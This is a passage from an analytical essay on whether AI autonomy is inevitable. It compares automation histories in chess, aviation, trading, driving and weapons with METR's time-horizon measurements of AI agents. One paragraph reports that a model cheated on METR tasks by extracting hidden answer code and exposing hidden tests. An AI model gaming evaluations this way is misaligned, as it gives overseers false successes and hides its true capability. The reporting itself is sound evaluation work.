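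Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects to the method of reasoning from past failures. He accepts that humanity is poorly coordinated at present, but he thinks Barnett and colleagues assume that this can't change. In his view, people's ability to act together has changed over time and may be growing. A civilisation that could make joint decisions would be able to choose which technologies to develop and in what order. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who are making human labour worthless.

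Some evidence supports him. No international body existed to stop the smuggling of British looms, but in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and almost all of them kept their word. However, those chemicals had affordable substitutes, and the agreement came only after more than a decade of growing scientific concern. Political institutions usually take generations to improve, while AI companies release new models every few months. Kulveit's own work on disempowerment adds to the doubt by describing how automation could weaken the citizens on whom such agreements depend.

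## Earlier automation in chess, aviation, finance, driving and weapons

Once a technology exists, people still have to decide how much to let it do without them. Chess programs, autopilots, trading software, driverless cars and automatic weapons have all existed long enough for us to compare what forecasters expected with what people did. In each field, people let machines make only some of the decisions, and how many depended on the machine's performance, the law, the consequences of accidents or what people preferred.

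### Chess

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The following year Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a program during the game. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, describes how the human share of the work then shrank. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s weaker players could still win games by leaving most of the play to several programs and choosing among the moves they suggested. From about 2007, by Gwern's estimate, teams increasingly lost because of their human member, sometimes because that person had clicked on the wrong square. Since then, people have contributed mainly by preparing openings before the game.

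A human partner makes a chess program stronger only while she corrects more mistakes than she adds. Suppose a program makes ten mistakes in 1,000 moves, and its partner corrects five of them but spoils two good moves. The team makes seven mistakes, so she is helping. A better program makes only two mistakes, so she has fewer to correct even though her skill hasn't changed. If she corrects one and still spoils two good moves, the team makes three mistakes, and the program would do better alone.

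Human help stopped being useful about ten years after Deep Blue's victory. But chess is unusually favourable to machines. The rules never change, both players have the same clear goal, and a program can practise on millions of games in which mistakes do no harm. The human partner also has no information about the position that the program lacks. A doctor or a lawyer may have learned something from a client that isn't in any computer's records, so her corrections can stay valuable even when the software reasons better than she does.

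Chess tournaments forbid players to consult a program during the game, and spectators follow the best human players even though a program on a phone would beat them. This preference for human players could limit automation in chess because people enjoy the contest itself. It would protect fewer jobs in bookkeeping, where customers mostly want correct accounts.

### Aviation

The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an automatic stabiliser near Paris in 1914, holding his hands in the air while the aircraft flew level. In 1947 an American military transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including the take-off and landing. Passenger flights began using automatic landing in 1965, but large airliners still carry at least two pilots.

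Around 1950 a long-distance airliner might carry a cockpit crew of five: two pilots, an engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better instruments and radios took over the work of the last three, and by about 1985 new airliners needed only the two pilots. The number then stayed at two for four decades, although a straight line through the 1950 and 1985 figures would have reached zero before 2010.

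The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, recently examined two ways to fly with fewer than two pilots at the controls. Under the first, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of the flight, while the other rested. Under the second, the plane would have only one pilot for the whole flight, perhaps with help from the ground. The pilots' association ECA objects that the first is a way to extend the maximum permitted working hours and that the industry intends the second as its next step.

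In June 2025, EASA concluded that more research and new technology would be needed before cockpit crews could be reduced (AIN, 2025). It found that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that a reduced crew was as safe as two pilots in present cockpits. Its main concerns were fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, physical needs such as going to the toilet, and how to detect that a lone pilot had become incapacitated.

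These concerns come from leaving one pilot alone with the autopilot, not from any fault in how the autopilot flies. The safest way to go from two pilots to none may therefore be to skip the single-pilot stage, because a lone pilot has human weaknesses and no colleague to make up for them. A manufacturer that skipped this stage would need a machine that could handle every emergency by itself, which is much harder to build and certify than a slightly better autopilot.

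The finding also depends on the burden of proof. EASA required evidence that flying with one pilot at the controls is equally safe and didn't get enough, but it didn't show that the practice is more dangerous. It left open the possibility of a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors the pilot's alertness and reduces workload, but wants airlines to prove such equipment first on flights with two pilots. Pilots' unions had campaigned hard against the change, and AFM.aero (2025) expected Airbus to continue its research.

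Gwern doubts that pilots make flying safer overall, since human error now causes most airline accidents. But accident statistics leave out most of the emergencies that pilots resolved. In January 2009 a crew landed an airliner on the Hudson River after birds had disabled both engines, and all 155 people survived. Five months later ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched itself off, the confused crew stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died. The second case supports Gwern's warning that overseers lose their skill. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 weigh against it. In both, software acting on a faulty sensor pushed the nose down and the pilots couldn't overcome it.

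Airlines also gain little from removing a pilot. If a pilot costs $300 an hour and the aircraft carries 200 passengers, the airline saves $1.50 per passenger per hour of flight. One crash, or a modest number of travellers refusing to board, could cost the airline more than it saves. Competition puts much less pressure on companies to break a rule when breaking it saves so little.

### Finance

In the 1980s most American share trades still needed a person on the exchange floor or at a telephone. By 2010 firms whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second accounted for about half of the volume, and their trading was too fast for a person to approve each order.

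On 1 August 2012, a trading program at the broker Knight Capital sent over 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 for customers. According to the American markets regulator, the SEC (2013), Knight had moved some of the program's code in 2005, breaking a function that nobody was meant to use but that Knight left in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August certain orders triggered the broken function. The program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

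That is about 1,500 orders a second. A clerk who approved one every five seconds would need almost 700 eight-hour days to approve them all. Knight traded 397 million shares and, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes, ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies without owning them. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

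Gwern finds the disaster unsurprising because a firm of this kind can't stay profitable with many people involved in its decisions. The SEC describes more ordinary failings at Knight. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alarms and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, a comparison software can make without waiting for a person. If the trading ran at an even pace, a limit that stopped the program after one minute would have kept it to about 9 million shares.

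The law already required brokers to control such risks. The SEC had adopted the rule in 2010 and used it for the first time against Knight. The $12 million penalty was under 3 per cent of what the firm had already lost. Finextra reports that a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with the trading firm Getco. The case qualifies the economic argument that liability makes firms careful, because a firm that would bear most of the cost of a rare disaster, as Knight did, can still neglect the controls that would prevent it.

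Regulators responded with more automatic limits. In March 2013 the SEC proposed Regulation SCI, which set technical standards for exchanges and other important trading systems, though WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that it wouldn't apply to brokers in general. After a sudden crash and recovery in May 2010, regulators had also begun to require pauses in trading when the price of a single share moved too far too quickly. Under rules in force since 2013, a 7 per cent fall in the main American share index stops all trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020.

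These rules let machines make almost every trade at full speed but give people time to think when something unusual happens. No regulator went back to requiring human approval of each order, so the competitive argument was right on that point. But people kept the authority to set limits in advance and decide when the machines had to stop.

### Driving

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts automated driving into six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. A level 4 car doesn't need anyone ready to take over within set areas and conditions. A level 5 car would drive itself wherever a human can drive. Level 3 has the same problem as flying with a lone pilot, since it relies on someone who has stopped paying attention to start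 driving well within seconds.

Forecasters expected self-driving cars to arrive sooner than they did. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to them within five years. Google's project, which began in 2009 and became the company Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla's robotaxis still had human monitors on board in February 2026, according to Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*. These forecasts were badly wrong about timing, but people who concluded from them that driverless cars would never come were also wrong.

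Waymo carried passengers on 15 million trips in 2025, three times as many as the year before. Its service reached 14 American cities on 2 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 by the end of October (Infobae, 2026, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*). In California, it completed a record of about 357,000 rides a week in September, but the total for the summer quarter was 3 per cent lower than for the spring (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

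*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on sales of $372 million in the third quarter. The division includes other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Saving the driver's wages is evidently not yet enough to make a robotaxi company profitable. Investors are funding the expansion because they expect autonomy to win later, not because competition forces it on them today.

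#### The safety record as an argument for delegation

Waymo's crash figures are probably the best evidence that automating a dangerous task can save lives. In an analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, Waymo (2026) reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. The analysis counts every crash, whoever was at fault. If these figures are right, requiring a human driver instead would lead to more injuries.

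The company estimates that its cars have had 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 instead of 50. Allowing for chance with so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82 and 99 per cent, a large improvement even at the low end, assuming the estimate for human drivers is correct. Deaths are harder to judge, because human drivers would have had only two or three over this distance at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped, though outside experts have reviewed some of the research.

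The argument applies to decisions that resemble driving. Almost everyone agrees that a car should reach its destination without hitting anybody, crashes are easy to count, and millions of human drivers provide a comparison. The passenger still chooses where to go. A government that wanted to let software set prison sentences could not count mistakes this way, because people disagree about which sentences are mistakes.

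A robotaxi's permission to drive is also easy to withdraw. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later gave up the service. Waymo itself kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026. A city can test driverless cars this way because it still has human drivers, buses and a regulator if the test goes badly.

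#### The people who help from a distance

A Waymo car that can't determine how to proceed can request guidance from a remote worker. The company's safety chief told the Senate in February 2026 that these workers give guidance and never drive the car, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). About 70 workers, half of them in the Philippines, are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

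*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) covers seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. From data later available in California, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help by Waymo cars in the state between July and September, or roughly one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the cars did not become less dependent on people, at least over those months.

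Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its software can reject a remote worker's suggestion, but federal investigators found that one of its cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a worker gave it incorrect information. The office also found that Tesla's remote staff may take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. "Driverless" therefore covers different kinds of human involvement. Waymo's cars have a great deal of task autonomy, but the service still relies on a small amount of human judgement.

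### Weapons

For decades, some weapons have fired without a person approving each shot. The American navy has used the Phalanx gun to defend ships since 1980, and in its automatic mode it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles. A crew may have only seconds before a missile hits, so approval could easily come too late. Errors can be fatal. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British jet and an American one for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

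Gwern expected the same logic to extend from defensive weapons to offensive ones. He argued that the Air Force couldn't recruit enough people to oversee its drones, that overwork was leading the overseers to approve decisions with little scrutiny, and that the Pentagon was "inevitably, sliding towards fully autonomous drone warfare". As evidence, he cited official papers from 2019 that had begun to discuss weapons whose decisions people would audit only afterwards.

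The war in Ukraine has added a reason for drone autonomy that Gwern didn't emphasise. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators, which makes a drone useless if it needs approval at the last moment. Manufacturers have therefore added software that guides the drone over the final stretch to a target that a person has picked. But Gwern's forecast has only partly come true. In November 2026 activists at the United Nations said that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet in widespread use, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

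#### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy has never ruled out autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts certain defensive systems that people supervise, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Because the directive is an internal policy, a later government can relax it without asking Congress or any other country.

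In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disagreed over who sets such limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence but argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough for them. The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to use AI for either purpose and objected to a supplier having a veto. When Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately.

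Anthropic objected because its models weren't reliable enough, so its objection would weaken as they improved. Neither side defended a permanent ban. The dispute shows how little one supplier can do alone, since the customer can punish it and go to a competitor. But the dispute is poor evidence that autonomous weapons are inevitable, because the customer said it didn't want them, and a government decides what its army buys.

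#### The talks at the United Nations

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons under it for more than a decade. Its decisions require consensus, so any member can block one. Even so, in 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in war.

The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A group of government experts will draft the text and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief,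 Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, so most governments evidently don't think these weapons are beyond control. But the states that refuse are among those most able to build the weapons, and a treaty without those states would leave out much of the problem. Autonomous weapons are therefore at most conditionally inevitable, because those few states could still agree to stop them.

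### The pattern across the five fields

| Field | What passed to machines | How long it took | What people kept | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The choice of moves | About 10 years from Deep Blue's victory until partners stopped helping | Preparing openings, and games between people | Performance at first, then preference |
| Aviation | Most routine flying | Over a century, with two pilots still on board | Command, and many emergencies | Law, which demands proof of safety |
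| Finance | The timing and price of most trades | About 25 years | Strategy, loss limits and trading halts | Law and the firm's own losses |
| Driving | All the driving in approved areas | 11 years from the start of Google's project to a public service | The destination, remote advice and permits | Performance, then permits |
| Weapons | Last-second defence, and a few attacks | Decades for defence | Most decisions to attack | Military policy, reliability and the fear of errors |

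Autonomy went furthest where mistakes did little harm, as in chess, or where waiting for a person defeated the purpose, as in share trading and missile defence. Where mistakes could kill people and a short delay did no harm, machines often took over the routine work but not full control, even after decades. This pattern suggests that autonomy is likely for narrow tasks where mistakes do little harm or waiting defeats the purpose. It isn't evidence that autonomy is inevitable for automation in general, because airliners have had capable autopilots for generations and still carry two pilots.

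Driving fits this pattern badly. A mistake can kill, and a taxi gains little from deciding in microseconds, yet thousands of cars now run without a driver. This seems to have happened because companies could save a whole wage, start in a few mapped districts and collect enough miles to show regulators a good safety record. Mistakes were expensive in finance too. Knight lost $460 million in a morning, but the industry did not slow its trading. Autonomy may instead advance where somebody can measure the mistakes and afford to pay for them. In that case, aviation might also become more autonomous if a manufacturer found a safe way to gather the evidence.

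These five well-known fields are also a small sample, and the software in each was built for one job. An airline that wanted to remove a pilot had to wait for a new cockpit, a new certificate and often a new aircraft, while a company can give a general AI agent a new task in an afternoon. The long pauses in the older cases may therefore overstate how much time people will have. The older cases also provide no evidence about goal autonomy, since the chess program, the autopilot and the Phalanx gun all worked towards goals that people had chosen.

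## Tests of how long AI systems can work alone

To judge whether general AI agents could work unattended, researchers need a measure that covers many kinds of task, from trivial to very hard. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the best-known such measure, the time horizon, in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. It is evidence about task autonomy, and therefore about the premise that autonomous systems are technically possible.

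### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its more than 100 tasks. It rates each task by the geometric mean of the successful times. If one programmer completes a task in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task, because the square root of 1 × 4 is 2.

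METR then connects an AI model to software tools, gives it the same instructions, and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the time a person needs, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. METR takes the 80 per cent horizon from the same curve.

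A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share them out. An example of a long task is repairing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

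### The trend so far

The figures below come from METR's measurements. Most are the rounded values given in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
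| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR gave only a lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, because METR's tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The figure for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours. A test can measure a model's limit only if it includes enough tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned readers to take the noise in the estimate seriously.

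Estimates of the growth rate depend on the period they cover. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A few months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) said the doubling time since 2024 may have been four months. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured, which gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 (METR, 2026).

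The newest measurement is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which gives METR's results on a set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

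These rates sound similar but have very different consequences. Growing from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes log₂(40/12), or about 1.7 doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 12 hours to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 12 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 7 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 6 months |
| 89 days | 17 times | 5 months |

Projecting forward from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 89-day rate gives a week-long horizon in July 2026, the four-month rate in September, and the seven-month rate in February 2027. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, which fits the four-month rate. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) had projected that agents would complete week-long software tasks by early 2027, which now looks slightly too cautious.

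This result favors the people who extrapolated, but it isn't a clean test, because METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks and the starting point was uncertain. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, a week's work was three doublings away. If it was 66 hours, the model could already do more than that.

### Why 50 per cent is not unattended work

An owner who leaves an agent alone needs to know how often it will fail, and a 50 per cent horizon describes tasks on which it fails half the time. A simple model shows how much shorter the tasks must be for higher reliability. Suppose that failure is equally likely in every minute of the work. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

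p = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would be 80 per cent reliable on tasks of just under four hours, 90 per cent reliable on tasks of 1 hour 49 minutes, and 99 per cent reliable on tasks of about 10 minutes.

Measured results can be worse than the simple model predicts. Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so the simple model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but The Decoder reports that METR found only 27 minutes. The values in the last column of this table come from a METR-style curve extended through the two measured figures.

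| Success rate | If failure is equally likely every minute | On a curve through METR's two figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The 7-second figure shows how far apart two reasonable curves can be, but it is not a measurement. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

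The simple model probably fails because an agent's mistakes aren't spread evenly over its work. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an agent that succeeds 50 per cent of the time on average can be dependable on some tasks and unable to do others at all. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks were which could safely leave the agent alone with some long ones, but would otherwise have to check everything.

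Reliability has also improved on METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as four hours, almost nine times the figure METR had published for Opus 4.5 less than five months earlier. Part of the difference may arise because METR changed its tasks in between. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50 per cent horizon. If so, 99 per cent reliability would still arrive, but later. Under the simple model, an agent that completes a task 99 per cent of the time needs a 50 per cent horizon 69 times the task's length. That is about six doublings, which would take 18 months at the 89-day rate and three and a half years at the seven-month rate.

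### What METR's tasks leave out

METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelance contractor would be. An employee who knows the project might finish much sooner, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work. Most of the tasks involve programming, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, it found similar exponential growth in horizons, but from very different levels.

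Real work is also messier than the tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they seldom have to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks severely penalise a single mistake. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

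Witkin adds that the sample of people is small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He is right that the hours on the chart don't translate into hours of office work. But the complaint about timing is less of a problem for the trend. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as they should have, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task, which could happen because unfamiliarity may slow someone more on a large project than on a small one.

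More recently, some models have cheated on these tests. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts at cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others it submitted intermediate work containing code that exposed the hidden tests. A score that counts such runs as successes overstates the model's skill at the task. Cheating is arguably worse than ordinary failure for an owner deciding whether to let the model work alone, because a false success is harder to notice.

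### Open-ended work

For its November update, METR added more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These models could finish a week of well-specified programming but did poorly at deciding what was worth doing. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of AI capability.

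#### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of a model, 35 per cent at launching it, and 25 per cent at writing the software that runs finished models for users.

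The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these discredit the famous charts. He calculates an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after allowing for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes from similar data at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

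A rough calculation shows how OpenAI's agents could improve so much while Naam's measure barely moved. It treats OpenAI's two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and fits METR's kind of curve to the success rates. The 50 per cent horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. A curve through two points is crude, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data. But the results suggest that agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, and only slightly more reliable on short ones.

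If that is right, the growth in METR's 50 per cent horizon carried over to real research at a somewhat slower rate and a much lower level, but most of the large gain in reliability on METR's tests did not. Alternatively, OpenAI's researchers may have given their agents harder assignments as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier data, which ran to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

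#### Comparing agents with people by cost

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tested AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1 per cent gain took a person about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500, though it considers the cost figure very uncertain. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The apparent gains of two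 older models were due to chance. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

This is evidence about whether autonomous systems have an advantage. For small amounts of this work, the best agents were already cheaper than people, but a laboratory with a larger budget would still have done better to pay a person, at least with models of that generation. The contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so much of their skill may lie in judging when to drop an idea and what to try next.

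### Whether the trend will continue

The main reason to extrapolate the trend is that it has continued through several changes in how companies build AI, and people who expected it to continue have mostly been right. When METR compared possible curves for models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. Such a curve looks like an exponential before growth slows, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

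AI might also help to sustain the growth by improving AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The cause matters for forecasts because a company can't keep accelerating its spending for ever, whereas help from AI could grow as the models improve.

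*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, up from three times before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A laboratory that spends 1 per cent of its budget on reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by 50 and still have half the budget for everything else. Once the share reaches half, the laboratory can at most double the amount without a larger budget. The slowdown hasn't happened yet, as the rate reported in November is still about ten times a year, but the forecast extends to 2027.

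Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in those two fields and warns that it may not be general. Slower progress elsewhere would fit the results on judgement, but a single measurement isn't enough to tell how fast that weakness is disappearing. METR would have to repeat its open-ended tasks on several generations of models to establish a trend.

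For longer projects, the growth rate matters far more than the exact starting point. Going from a 40-hour week to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. Agents would reach a year-long horizon around the middle of 2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or around the end of 2029 if each takes seven. Both dates are soon by the standards of law and politics, but they apply to well-specified software tasks with a 50 per cent chance of success, and most jobs consist of other kinds of work.

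### From a test score to permission

A success in these tests is firmer evidence than a failure. If an agent completes a week-long programming task without cheating, unattended work of that kind is possible. A failure shows only that this model, with these tools and instructions, couldn't do the task at the time. Results since 2022 support the claim that task autonomy is technically possible for a growing range of well-specified computer work. They give much less support for labour autonomy, because a worker also has to notice what needs doing, and almost none for goal autonomy, because METR or an employer set every goal.

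These tests can't show that people will grant AI systems autonomy, because the testers grant it at the start. METR lets the agent act without approval in an environment built for the test, where a wrong answer lowers the score. An employer, by contrast, has to decide whether to give the same agent access to customers' money. When Claude Mythos Preview set its record, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* predicted that the score alone wouldn't persuade American companies to hand over control.

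A long time horizon at 50 per cent success is a good reason to use an agent under supervision. Suppose a company has ten tasks that would each take an employee 12 hours. It gives them to an agent that succeeds half the time, and the employee spends an hour checking each result. She then does the five failed tasks herself. Her work takes 70 hours (10 for checking and 60 for the failed tasks) instead of 120, which saves the company 50 hours. Without the checks, the company would save all 120 hours, but it would not know which half of the work was wrong.

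Greater reliability weakens the case for checking, as the economic argument predicts. At 50 per cent reliability, the employee finds one failure for every two hours of checking, and at 99 per cent she finds one for every 100 hours. If her time costs $150 an hour, each failure she catches at the 99 per cent rate costs the company $15,000. A company that produces internal web pages would stop checking long before its agent became that reliable. A bank using the same agent would keep paying for checks if one undetected error in its payment software could cost it millions.

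## Records of how much autonomy AI systems are given in use

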